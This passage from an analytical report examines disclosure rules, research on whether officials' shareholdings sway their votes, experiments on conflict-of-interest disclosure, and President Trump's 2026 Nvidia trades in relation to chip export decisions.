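The lack of convictions could reflect deterrence or weak enforcement. No court has ruled on what prosecutors must prove when a member of Congress trades after a confidential briefing.

### Value ranges from 1978

GAO reported in December 2024 that Congress set the value ranges and reporting thresholds on executive branch officials' financial disclosure forms in 1978 and has not adjusted them for inflation. The $1,000 threshold for reporting an asset would be nearly $5,000 in today's money. OGE can update the confidential form by regulation, but only Congress can change the public one.

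GAO urged Congress to modernise the public form and asked OGE to renew its 2005 proposals, which predate the STOCK Act. Earlier reviewers mostly wanted officials to report less, with higher thresholds and fewer value ranges. Dropping small bank accounts from the form would do no harm, but fewer ranges could make it even harder to tell whether an official's chip shares exceed a legal limit.

GAO also found that OGE had not certified a blind trust since before 2014. Officials dealt with conflicts in other ways, including waivers. In 2023, agencies granted 147 waivers for interests they considered too small to matter, and another 353 to members of advisory committees.

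### What a transaction report hides after a chip rule

The H20 decision of April 2025 shows how little a transaction report can reveal. Suppose a senator had heard about the licence requirement in advance and sold Nvidia shares on 15 April, when they closed at about $112, the day before they fell 6.9%. The report would not have been due until 30 May, when the shares were trading at about $135.

By then the senator would appear to have missed a 20% gain, and a researcher who measured returns over 45 days would record the sale as unprofitable. But the senator could have bought the shares back on 16 April for 6.9% less, and would not have had to disclose that purchase until 31 May.

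Nvidia's executives must report their trades within two business days. Under that deadline, the senator's sale would have become public by 17 April, while reporters were still writing about the price fall. The senator would still have kept the profit, but would have been much more likely to face questions.

The value ranges hide the size of the benefit. The table gives the loss that a seller would have avoided on 16 April.

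| Range on the form | Loss avoided |
|---|---|
| $15,001 to $50,000 | about $1,000 to $3,500 |
| $250,001 to $500,000 | about $17,000 to $34,500 |
| $1,000,001 to $5,000,000 | $69,000 to $345,000 |
| $5,000,001 to $25,000,000 | $345,000 to $1.7 million |

If the shares belong only to a spouse or dependent child, the form can give the value as over $1 million. The form also gives the date of a trade but not the hour, so when an official buys shares on the day of an announcement, a reader can't tell whether the purchase came before or after the news.

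Trades around confidential licence decisions are even harder to check. An outsider may know when an official sold Nvidia shares but not when the official learned that BIS would refuse an application. Licensing officers who file only the yearly confidential form don't report individual trades, so even the department's ethics office may never learn the date of a sale.

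## Studies of whether holdings change official decisions

Studies of votes in the House of Representatives have found that members were more likely to vote for a bill if they owned shares that would gain from it. These studies address whether private wealth changes public decisions more directly than studies of trading profits do. But nearly all of them concern banks, carmakers and the wider stock market rather than chips. Members who own bank shares may also think differently about banks, so it is hard to tell whether owning the shares changed their votes.

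### Five House votes on banks and carmakers

In *The Private Interests of Public Officials*, Peterson and Grose (2020) compared House members' investments with their votes on five occasions between 1999 and 2008. They recorded more than 100,000 assets from disclosure forms, many of them handwritten. For each vote, they chose the companies with the most at stake. For the 1999 banking law, for example, they chose Citicorp and Travelers, which had merged under a temporary waiver and needed the law to stay together.

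Peterson and Grose then estimated how the chance of a yes vote changed with the proportion of a member's share portfolio invested in those companies. They controlled for the member's party, ideology, total wealth and campaign donations, and for the district's income, unemployment, presidential vote and jobs in the affected industry. The table compares a member who owned none of the shares with one whose holding was one standard deviation above the average. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as far from zero. These probabilities were calculated from the paper's estimates and margins of error.

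| Vote | Shares counted | Change in chance of a yes vote | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and insurance mergers, 1999 | Citicorp, Travelers | +1.1 points | 17% |
| Looser rules for derivatives, 2000 | Five large banks | No clear effect | 25% |
| Bank rescue, first vote, 2008 | Failed or restructured financial firms | +5 points | 10% |
| Bank rescue, second vote, 2008 | Failed or restructured financial firms | +5 points | 15% |
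| Carmaker rescue, 2008 | General Motors, Ford | +8 points | 0.1% |

Peterson and Grose treat four of the five votes as support for their theory. They accept results at the 10% level and, judging by their figures, test only for an effect in the expected direction. Only the carmaker vote meets the more usual 5% standard, which allows for an effect in either direction. All the estimates are in the same direction, which helps their case, but the two bank-rescue votes were four days apart and involved nearly the same people, so they are not independent evidence.

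The bank-rescue results have another weakness. The shares were in companies that had already collapsed or restructured, so some owners had little left to save. They may instead have learned from their losses how serious the crisis was.

Congress had put the new derivatives rules inside a large spending bill, which a member could support for many other reasons. Anyone studying votes on chip bills will face the same problem if Congress passes its chip-export measures as part of the defence bill.

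Peterson and Grose call their findings "associational", because nobody assigned shares to members at random. Peterson went further in the NC State press release *Study Suggests Financial Holdings Influenced Key Votes For House Lawmakers*, saying that many legislators were more likely to follow their holdings than their campaign positions. The results don't show this, because even if the shares caused the whole difference, at least nine in ten of the members in these comparisons would have voted the same way without them.

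### Bank shareholders and the 2008 rescue

The House rejected the $700 billion bank rescue by 205 votes to 228 on 29 September 2008, then passed a revised version on 3 October. *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy* (Tahoun and van Lent, 2019) studies both votes. At the start of 2008, 126 of the 434 members owned shares in banks or life insurers.

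In the first vote, the estimated chance of supporting the rescue was 67% for these investors and 41% for everyone else. In the second, it was 73% and 54%. Tahoun and van Lent describe investors as almost 60% more likely to vote yes. That fits the first vote but not the second, in which they were about 35% more likely.

Investors also differed from other members in ways that could affect their votes. Tahoun and van Lent compared investors with non-investors from the same party who had received similar donations from banks and whose voters opposed the rescue to a similar degree. The gap in the first vote shrank from 26 percentage points to about 12, or to 13 when they matched members by ideology instead of party. The matched estimates are better because they compare more similar people.

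Even a 12-point gap has at least three possible explanations. Investors may have wanted to protect their money. They may have bought bank shares because they already thought banks were vital to the economy, and supported the rescue for the same reason. Or watching their shares fall may have alerted them to the danger sooner. Economists call this an identification problem, because several causes would produce the same correlation between owning bank shares and supporting the rescue.

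Tahoun and van Lent tried several ways to narrow down the causes:

- **Former investors.** Fifty-six members had owned financial shares between 2004 and 2007 but had none at the start of 2008. They were no more likely to support the rescue than members who had never invested, which suggests that a general liking for banks was not enough. But people who sell their bank shares may have lost faith in banks, so former investors may not share current investors' beliefs.
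- **Spouses' pensions.** Among 84 members whose spouses had investment-based pensions, those whose spouse's pension lost money in 2008 were about 23 points more likely to vote yes. A member's beliefs can't change the return on a spouse's pension. However, the returns covered the whole year, including three months after the vote. More than half of the pensions also reportedly gained in a year when the S&P 500 fell by over a third, so the figures may include new contributions.
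- **Unrelated votes.** Bank shares did not consistently predict votes on seven other bills, including a trade agreement with Peru. A general pro-business outlook is therefore a less likely explanation.

An earlier version of the study, Tahoun and van Lent (2010), *Personal wealth interests of politicians and government intervention in the economy*, separated shares in local banks from shares in banks based in other states. Only the out-of-state shares predicted votes, which counts against the idea that members were voting to help employers in their own states. But among members who voted no the first time, donations from the financial industry predicted who changed their vote, while bank shares did not.

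The link between shares and votes was stronger among members who had no opponent in the next election. In that group, investors were 32 percentage points more likely than non-investors to vote yes, compared with 18.5 points among members who faced an opponent. In the second vote, the gap was also wider in districts where many voters opposed the rescue, because non-investors there were much less likely to support it. Both results are consistent with members weighing their own money against their chances of re-election, though a strong belief in the rescue could produce the same pattern.

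In the Senate, richer members were somewhat more likely to support the rescue, but owning financial shares made no clear difference. With only 99 votes, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Senators had also helped to negotiate the bill, so they had less freedom to vote against it.

In their working paper, *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and the Stabilization of Financial Markets* (2016), Tahoun and van Lent concluded that wealth rather than belief explained the votes. In their 2019 article, they accepted that the data cannot separate the effect of wealth from that of belief or better information. Yet in a short summary for the journal's website, they again argued that the pension results pointed to wealth. The article's more cautious conclusion is right, since a loss on a spouse's pension can inform a member as well as give them a motive.

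### Which banks received aid

Once the rescue became law, the Treasury decided which banks to help. These decisions resemble chip licensing more closely than a vote in Congress does, because officials were choosing between companies. The 2010 version of Tahoun and van Lent's study examined 555 listed banks and life insurers, 295 of which the government had approved for aid by November 2009. The 2019 article omits this part of the research.

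Tahoun and van Lent looked at the bank shares owned by members of three congressional committees that oversaw the programme. They allowed for each bank's size, debts, recent share performance, political donations and any politicians on its board. Banks in which members of the Senate Finance Committee and the House Financial Services Committee owned more shares were more likely to receive aid, and tended to receive more of it and sooner. Shares owned by the rest of Congress made no clear difference.

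The connection was strongest for the committees' leaders. Together, the chairs and the senior members from the other party owned an average of over $55,000 in each bank that received aid and less than $500 in each of the others. Ordinary committee members' holdings averaged about $6,700 per bank in both groups. If committee members simply knew more about banks and picked the healthy ones, the ordinary members' investments should have followed the same pattern as the leaders'.

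These averages are less striking when compared with those for members outside the committees, who owned on average about $155,000 in each aided bank and $14,000 in each of the others. Those members had little influence over the programme, so most of the difference probably arose because aided banks were larger and more popular with investors. The leaders' result therefore depends on how well the statistical model allowed for size and popularity. A few large investments could also account for much of that result.

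Tahoun and van Lent could not see which banks had applied for aid, so they could not distinguish banks that never wanted it from banks the Treasury refused. The programme's inspector general found no evidence of undue outside influence on the decisions.

One case shows how a legislator's holdings could affect a decision without a vote. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, had helped found Central Pacific Bank and owned between $350,000 and $700,000 of its shares. While the bank's application was pending, one of his aides called a regional office of the federal bank regulator. The Treasury approved the application soon afterwards, although the bank reportedly did not meet the criteria. Inouye acknowledged the call but said he had not tried to influence the outcome. The timing does not prove that the call affected the decision.

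### Farming, debt and taxes

In the oldest study, Welch and Peters examined members' agricultural investments in 1983 and found no direct link with their votes on farming, according to Peterson and Grose. Private interests may add little in farm policy, because members from farming districts already have strong electoral reasons to support farmers. Chip exports are different, since few voters have a direct stake in whether Nvidia can sell to China.

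Grose also studied the House vote in August 2011 to raise the limit on federal borrowing. Investors feared that the stock market would crash if the House refused. According to a summary by Good Authority, a political science website, a member with $30,000 in shares and $30,000 in a retirement account had an estimated 59.8% chance of voting yes. With $500,000 in each, the chance was 66.4%, and with $1.5 million in each it was 78.3%. Grose found the effect among members whose investments suggested they disliked risk.

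The debt vote is weak evidence of a conflict of interest, because a member could sensibly vote to prevent a crash without thinking about their own portfolio.

Wealth may also affect votes on tax. *Democratization, Personal Wealth of Politicians and Voting Behavior* (Machielsen, 2026) uses estates to measure the wealth of Dutch politicians between about 1850 and 1920. Richer politicians were more likely to vote against fiscal legislation. This could reflect self-interest, but richer politicians may also have grown up among opponents of taxation.

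### Investing can change votes without a profit motive

Amiram, Chircop and Kröchert, in *Do Financial Investment Decisions Affect Individuals’ Non-Financial Decisions?*, tested whether members of Congress learn from the companies whose shares they own. Using investments and votes from 2004 to 2014, they measured how often each member voted against their party's leader. To rule out self-interest and exchanges of favours with companies, they chose votes that should not have affected the value of the members' shares.

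Members who bought shares for the first time became more likely to break with their party on how government agencies should run. Amiram and colleagues suggest that these members had learned about audits and management from the companies they invested in. A fixed ideology cannot explain the change, because the study compared each member with their own earlier record, but a shift in ideology could have led some members both to start investing and to vote differently.

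Natural disasters provide a better test because members cannot choose when they happen. When a disaster struck the home county of a company that members had invested in, those members became more likely to break with their party on housing bills. There was no such effect when the disaster years were chosen at random.

Amiram and colleagues also found that legislators who owned drug company shares broke with their party more often on food bills, and that those who owned tobacco shares did so on crime bills. These links are less convincing. Tobacco companies care about cigarette smuggling, but that has little obvious connection to a vote on street gangs.

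If members learn from their investments, a member who owns Nvidia stock might support chip exports because they have read the company's arguments rather than because they want a higher share price. The public could still get a worse policy, since a shareholder is likely to hear Nvidia's side more often than its critics'. Selling the shares would remove the financial motive but not what the member had already learned.

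### How to separate ownership from belief

The ideal experiment would give Nvidia shares to randomly chosen officials and compare their decisions with those of other officials. No government will do this, but some real situations come close.

Inherited shares are useful for these studies because the heir did not choose them. Researchers could compare a member who inherited Nvidia shares with one who inherited shares of similar value in a supermarket chain. They should include heirs who later sold, because those who keep the shares may be the ones who believe in the company. The main drawback is that few members will have inherited shares in relevant companies.

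A forced sale removes an official's financial interest but leaves their beliefs much the same. If an official favoured exports before selling Nvidia shares and became more sceptical afterwards, the shares may have influenced the earlier view. But officials often sell when they start a new job, and the job itself can change their views. Researchers would need to compare them with colleagues who started similar jobs at the same time and had nothing to sell.

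Researchers can also use the shares that officials owned before an issue arose. Tahoun and van Lent used holdings from nine months before the rescue votes, so members could not have bought the shares in anticipation of the bill. This method does not rule out the influence of long-standing beliefs, since someone who has admired banks for 20 years may have owned their shares for just as long.

### Tariff exemptions and political connections

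The closest evidence from trade policy concerns donations rather than shares. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas studied about 7,000 requests by listed companies for exemptions from the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials decided these requests case by case, much as BIS decides chip licences, and approved about 15% of them.

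A typical increase in a company's past donations to Republicans raised its chance of getting an exemption by about four percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by about three. These opposite effects suggest that politics influenced the decisions, because donations to either party should have helped if donors simply wrote better applications.

Political connections differ from personal holdings in that the company starts the relationship by donating, and the money goes to a campaign or party rather than to the official. The official who approves the exemption may own nothing that rises in value. Selling shares would not prevent this kind of favouritism, and an ethics officer who checked the official's investments would not find it.

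Tahoun had earlier found that members of Congress tended to own shares in companies that donated to them, and that these companies won more government contracts. In the bank-rescue study, Tahoun and van Lent therefore measured how closely each member's bank shares matched donations from the same banks. Accounting for this match hardly changed the link between shares and votes, so donations probably do not fully explain it.

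### A test for chip votes

Researchers could use similar methods to study the CHIPS Act and the export bills of 2025 and 2026. Chip companies have different interests in these bills, so the test could be more demanding than in the bank studies.

| Bill | Owners with a financial reason to support it | Owners with a financial reason to oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act, 2022: subsidies for American chip factories | Intel, Micron | None obvious |
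| GAIN AI Act: American customers before exports | Microsoft | Nvidia |
| AI Overwatch Act: no Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months | Some cloud companies | Nvidia |

A committed free trader might oppose both the subsidies and the export bans, while an official worried about China might support both. Neither belief alone explains why officials who own Intel stock would be unusually supportive of subsidies, or why those who own Nvidia stock would be unusually opposed to export bans but no different from their colleagues on subsidies.

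The data are mostly public. Researchers could find members' shareholdings in the annual forms for 2019, before Congress began work on the CHIPS Act, and for 2021, before the first AI chip controls, then update them using the transaction reports. They should calculate how much each member stood to gain or lose from each bill, using both the top and bottom of the reported ranges. Votes on the whole defence bill would be a poor measure of support for the export bills, so it would be better to use co-sponsorship, committee votes and amendments.

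A study should compare members who own Nvidia shares with members of the same party who own similar amounts of other technology shares, and with members who used to own Nvidia. It should also allow for donations, local chip factories and data centres, and each member's record on China before 2022. The enormous rise in Nvidia's share price helps, because two members who invested the same sum in different chipmakers years ago may now have very different amounts at stake, through luck as much as judgement.

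The results would count against bias if members who owned Nvidia shares voted like similar members who owned other technology shares, if former owners voted like current ones, and if members with $1 million at stake behaved no differently from those with $10,000. The estimates would also have to be precise. If 40 of 430 House members owned Nvidia shares and the House was evenly split on a bill, the margin of error on the difference between owners and non-owners would be about 16 percentage points. An analysis of a single vote could therefore easily miss an effect as large as the eight points in the carmaker study. Researchers would need to combine many votes and co-sponsorship decisions before treating a null result as reassuring.

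Researchers would still learn nothing from congressional votes about the officials who decide licences. The Commerce Department's inspector general could study those officials by matching confidential licence files with ethics forms. The best comparison would be between officers who reviewed applications for similar chips and similar buyers, especially if managers assigned the applications by workload rather than by an officer's interests or expertise. If officers who owned small, legal amounts of Nvidia shares recommended approval no more often than their colleagues, that would be evidence that the current dollar limits are low enough.

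## Experiments and surveys on disclosure, bias and public trust

Researchers can randomly assign a small financial interest to volunteers, though not to officials, and measure how it affects their judgement. In these experiments, people interpreted the same facts differently depending on which conclusion would earn them money. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict often gave worse advice than those who did not disclose it, and disclosure helped mainly when advisers could choose to give up the conflict instead. Survey experiments have found that people trust politicians less after reading about their share trading, even when the trades lose money.

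### Reading the same file from two sides

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments based on a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one side and gave everyone the same case file. Participants guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. If they failed, the judge's award applied and both sides paid costs.

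Participants on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $14,500 higher on average than those on the driver's side, even though both sides earned the same bonus for an accurate guess. When participants learned their side only after reading the file, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%. The bias therefore seems to arise while people read and weigh the evidence, rather than when they decide what to say about it.

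Warning participants about the bias made little difference, because they expected to find it in their opponents. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut failed negotiations from 35% to 4%.

Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study that found the same bias in experienced negotiators. The researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards that negotiate pay in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own. The unions tended to name districts with higher teacher pay than those the boards named.

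A BIS official who already owns Nvidia shares when a licence application arrives is in much the same position as a participant who knew their side before reading. But the participants had to argue for a side, while an official is supposed to be neutral, so an official with a modest holding may be less biased than the participants were. Even a few dollars at stake was enough to bias the participants, though.

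### Coins, houses and disclosed conflicts

Disclosure is supposed to protect people by telling them how far to trust advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by having students estimate the value of coins in jars. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, the researchers divided 147 students into advisers, who could examine each jar closely, and estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away. The adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the estimator read before guessing.

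Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value and less for a worse one. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they had no conflict. The others earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. In half of these conflicted groups, a printed notice under the advice disclosed to the estimator how the adviser was paid.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, reported a more realistic version. Cain's dissertation describes it as an experiment with 261 people, in which estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers also knew what similar houses had sold for. Advisers with a disclosed conflict had to handwrite the disclosure, and each pair stayed together for all four houses. The table gives the averages for the conflicted advisers and their estimators.

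| | Coins, conflict hidden | Coins, conflict disclosed | Houses, conflict hidden | Houses, conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice above the adviser's own best estimate | $3.32 | $7.10 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Gap between the advice and the estimator's guess | $5.17 | $7.64 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Estimator's guess | $16.81 | $18.14 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.59 | $1.25 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

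In both experiments, advisers exaggerated much more when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. In the house experiment, disclosure raised the average suggestion by about $19,000, but estimators marked it down by only about $14,000 more than they did without disclosure.

The harm to estimators is less certain than the increase in bias. Disclosure did not significantly raise their guesses about the houses, although it significantly lowered their earnings. In the coin experiment, the fall in earnings was just short of significant at the usual 5% level. Most people in that experiment also underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the true value. With disclosure, the average guess almost matched the true average of $18.16, but individual guesses were more scattered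 and so less accurate.

### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners comply

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two reasons why disclosure can make advice worse. Advisers who expect the listener to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. Follow-up studies found stronger evidence for moral licensing, as participants judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. The evidence on deliberate exaggeration was mixed, because a smaller group of advisers toned their advice down for fear that the listener would ignore it.

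Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, participants chose between two die rolls, one of which offered prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers won a prize only if the participant picked the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of participants complied if they didn't know about the conflict and 81% if the adviser disclosed it. Participants who were told about the conflict trusted the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable about seeming to call the adviser corrupt or refusing to help.

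Something similar could happen in a government meeting. If a senior official announces that they own Nvidia shares and then recommends a licence, a junior colleague who objects may seem to be accusing them. In the experiments, participants resisted bad advice more often when someone other than the adviser privately told them about the conflict, when they made their choice out of the adviser's sight, or when they had time to think.

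### When disclosure helps

In all these experiments, the adviser could not avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers refuse it. Their advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of the grid. When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure again increased the bias, raising the average overstatement from 29 dots to 92.

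Sah and Loewenstein then offered a new group of advisers a choice between $5 if the other person guessed accurately and $10 if they guessed at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 offer, which gave them a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose their choice, 33% did. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the proportion of accurate guesses rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned down the $10 offer gave ethical reasons, and they earned less on average than those who accepted it.

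A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, had a similar result. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 24% when it was voluntary. Every adviser in the voluntary group who refused the conflict chose to say so.

But disclosure improved advice only because some advisers gave up the conflict. Those who still accepted it overstated the number of dots in the third experiment by about 146 when they had to disclose it and 144 when they didn't.

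Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to a conflicted adviser when they also heard from an unconflicted one, but only if they received both opinions together, knew each adviser's interests and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. They also cite experiments in which disclosure worked better after many rounds of feedback, or when listeners could punish a biased adviser. These conditions are rare in licensing. Several departments may review the same application, but BIS may not learn for years whether a chip sale was a mistake.

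In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is little help with export licences, because companies can't choose to apply to another agency instead of BIS.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of many of the experiments that favour disclosure. They argue that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. This objection is weaker against Sah and Loewenstein's result, which depended on advisers refusing the conflict rather than on listeners detecting bias.

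### How far the results apply to senior officials

The participants were mostly students, alumni and local residents who gave anonymous advice for a few dollars. Senior officials could damage their careers, and reporters read their disclosure forms. Public scrutiny should deter an official from knowingly favouring a company, but it is less likely to stop a bias the official doesn't notice. The lawsuit experiments therefore probably apply to officials better than the other experiments, especially since the Pennsylvania negotiators were experienced and publicly accountable.

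The increase in exaggeration after disclosure may be smaller in government. An official's advice goes to colleagues who know the subject and can check it, and Cain expects disclosure to help experienced people such as managers in government agencies. Colleagues can also take a conflicted official off the case, whereas the estimators in the experiments could only discount the advice. But licence recommendations are usually confidential, so the press can see the official's shares but not the advice. An official with a waiver may also feel entitled to give biased advice because the government has already approved the conflict, an effect psychologists call moral licensing, though none of these experiments tested waivers.

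Press scrutiny should make officials more willing to give up a conflicting asset if their disclosure forms are public and the asset is easy to sell. The fall in senators' trading after the STOCK Act is consistent with this, but may have other causes. A licensing officer who files a confidential form risks less damage to their reputation. An official with a large stake in a private AI company may lose far more by selling than from bad press.

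### Share trading and trust in Congress

Alam and Rai (2025), in *Knowledge of politician stock trading reduces congressional legitimacy*, tested whether reading about lawmakers' trades changes people's opinion of Congress. In January 2025 they recruited 506 American citizens online. Half read a report with graphs on how members of Congress had made large profits in 2024 and beaten the S&P 500 by a wide margin. The other half read a report of similar length on members' education. Everyone then rated Congress and the laws it passes.

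Average trust was 2.42 among those who read about trading and 3.05 among the others, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Those who read about trading also rated Congress as more corrupt and less legitimate. They were less willing to obey its laws, but this gap was smaller, at 4.93 compared with 5.21, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Alam told PsyPost that he had not been sure there would be any effect on obedience.

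In a second experiment, 664 people read about a fictional congressman. One group read only about his work on legislation. The other groups also read that he had traded shares in industries he legislated on, and had either made or lost a lot of money.

| Average rating | No trading mentioned | Traded at a loss | Traded at a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in him | 3.75 | 2.53 | 2.22 |
| How corrupt he seems | 3.33 | 4.58 | 5.19 |
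| Willingness to obey his laws | 4.71 | 3.85 | 3.66 |

Most of the damage occurred even when he lost money, so envy of his profits can't be the main reason. This matters for members of Congress in general, because studies have found that most do no better than the market. An official whose Nvidia shares had done badly could truthfully say so and still lose the public's trust.

The experiments probably exaggerate how much such news matters in ordinary life. Participants answered immediately after reading about one subject, and Alam and Rai did not test whether the effect lasted. The first experiment compared bad news about Congress with neutral information, so another kind of scandal might have done as much harm. Participants could also easily say they would be less willing to obey a law when nobody had asked them to obey one. Few citizens have to follow export rules, and the companies that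 do can be fined for ignoring them.

Alam and Rai suggest that limits on trading could restore some trust. A UC San Diego statement on the study describes such reforms as "credibility-enhancing displays", costly signals that lawmakers want to serve the public. The suggestion is plausible, but no participant in the two main experiments read about a politician who had sold his shares or accepted a ban.

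### Opinion polls

In a 2023 University of Maryland survey, 86% of both Republicans and Democrats favoured a ban on trading by members of Congress, according to KPBS (2025), a public broadcaster in San Diego.

The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states for the 2026 midterm elections. More than half said that government corruption was "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and fewer said the same of the cost of living (Associated Press' *U.S. House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president*, 2026). About six in ten said that President Trump puts his personal interests ahead of the country's (WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

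Corruption's rank among voters' concerns depends on the poll and how pollsters ask the question. In a CNBC survey quoted in Political Wire's *Corruption Is Now the Top Voter Issue* (2026), 36% of 1,000 registered voters named corruption among the country's most important issues, compared with 34% for food prices. A two-point lead could easily be chance in a sample of that size. Two weeks earlier, the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) had reported that the economy came first. Even in the AP poll, most voters chose the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country.

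"Government corruption" is also a broad phrase. A voter might have been thinking of bribery, campaign donations or a politician's family business, and Democrats had spent months accusing the President and his allies of corruption. These polls are good evidence that voters care about officials enriching themselves, but they don't measure concern about chip policy.

Polls on a trading ban also don't show what respondents think should happen to shares that officials already own. The bill that the House expects to vote on in the second week of December would stop members of Congress, the President, the Vice President and Supreme Court justices from buying shares while in office, and would require them to give at least seven days' notice before selling. Under the bill, an official who already owned Nvidia shares could keep them while making decisions about the company, which people who told pollsters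 they supported a ban may not have expected.

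## The record on President Trump, his family and chip decisions

President Trump has a large financial conflict of interest in chip policy. His investment accounts held Nvidia shares worth between $13 million and $62 million in August 2026, and he personally announced that the company could sell its H200 chip to China. No public evidence shows that he chose the trades or that the shares changed a decision. The White House says outside managers run the accounts and that he has no conflicts of interest. A deal between his family's crypto company and a senior Emirati official raises harder questions, because the official also controls a company that wanted American chips.

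### Thousands of trades

The President's accounts made 3,642 trades between 6 January and 30 March 2026, according to data that CBS News extracted from a scanned disclosure form for *3,600 stock trades in 3 months* (2026). The 2,346 purchases and 1,296 sales involved 1,026 companies and funds and were worth between $212 million and $695 million in total.

Other counts differ mainly because they include different transactions. Bloomberg's *Trump’s More Than 3,700 Trades Astonish Wall Street Insiders* (2026) gives a higher figure because the President filed two reports that week, and the second listed another 69 transactions, mostly in bonds. The senators who wrote to him in August counted 3,555 "individual stock trades", so they probably left out funds and bonds.

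Trump's earlier transaction reports showed mostly bond trades, but the annual report that OGE released on 30 June 2026 also showed heavy share trading in 2025. Senator Warren's office cites one estimate of more than 14,000 share trades that year and a Bloomberg count of 21,000 trades, presumably of all kinds.

CNBC found 103 Nvidia trades by Trump investment accounts between January 2025 and August 2026, worth between $27 million and $97.5 million, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Investment Accounts Logged 103 Nvidia Trades Through August* (2026). The dollar figures measure turnover. If an account buys $1 million of shares, sells them and buys them back, it has traded $3 million but owns only $1 million.

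### Nvidia purchases and government decisions

| Date in 2026 | Purchases by the President's accounts | News that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | $500,001 to $1 million of Nvidia; $50,001 to $100,000 of AMD | 13 January: BIS eases the rule for the H200 and MI325X |
| 10 February | $1 million to $5 million of Nvidia | Same day: Vice President Vance announces approval of 41,000 more Nvidia chips for Armenia |
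| 2 September | Up to $350,000 of Nvidia, in two purchases | Late October: reports about Nvidia's chief executive begin, and the shares fall |

The January purchases look less suspicious beside the BIS rule because the President had announced the H200 decision four weeks earlier and had said that AMD would get the same treatment. Beyond what was public, an insider on 6 January would have known only the date and details of the rule, which were worth much less than the decision itself.

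The January purchase also added little to the President's conflict of interest, because his accounts already held at least $12 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026). If a decision raised the share price by 5%, he would gain at least $600,000 on those shares and at most $50,000 on the ones bought in January.

The Armenian approval is an even weaker explanation for the February purchase. The whole data-centre project will cost $4 billion, less than 0.1% of what Nvidia was worth at the time, so the news was unlikely to move the share price much. NOTUS's *Trump Bought Corporations’ Stock as His Administration Boosted Their Business* (2026) instead compares the purchase with a computing deal that Nvidia announced with Meta a week later, but that was an agreement between two companies, not a government decision.

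The Nvidia purchase was part of a large reshuffle on 10 February. That day, the accounts sold between $5 million and $25 million each of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and also bought at least $1 million each of Boeing and the Taser maker Axon.

A decision in May was worth more to the President than either of these purchases. On 14 May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 4%. IBTimes UK's *Trump Bought Nvidia Stock* (2026) puts the President's stake at $1 million to $5 million at the time, but that excludes shares he owned before January. If the accounts still held $12 million of Nvidia, the rise added at least $480,000 to their value. He was in Beijing that day with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom he had personally asked to join the trip.

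The September purchases were badly timed. Mollman (2026), in *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX*, reports that they came weeks before the scandal over which Huang lost his job. Anyone who had known about the scandal in advance would have sold rather than bought.

The public learned of the early trades late. The law required a report on the 6 January purchase by 20 February, but the President did not sign it until 8 May, 77 days after the deadline. According to a handwritten note on the form, he paid late fees.

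### The White House's reply

White House spokesman Davis Ingle told ABC News that outside financial institutions manage the President's portfolio in discretionary accounts, where the manager decides what to buy without asking the owner. He said the managers use computer-based models to copy recognised indexes such as the Schwab 1000, which covers about 1,000 large American companies. He also said neither the President nor his family can influence what the managers buy or when. The Trump Organization, the family's company, said the President and his family get no advance notice of trades.

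Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point when Senator Warren pressed him to investigate. He told a Senate hearing that the President "is not sitting in the Oval Office" running a high-frequency trading strategy.

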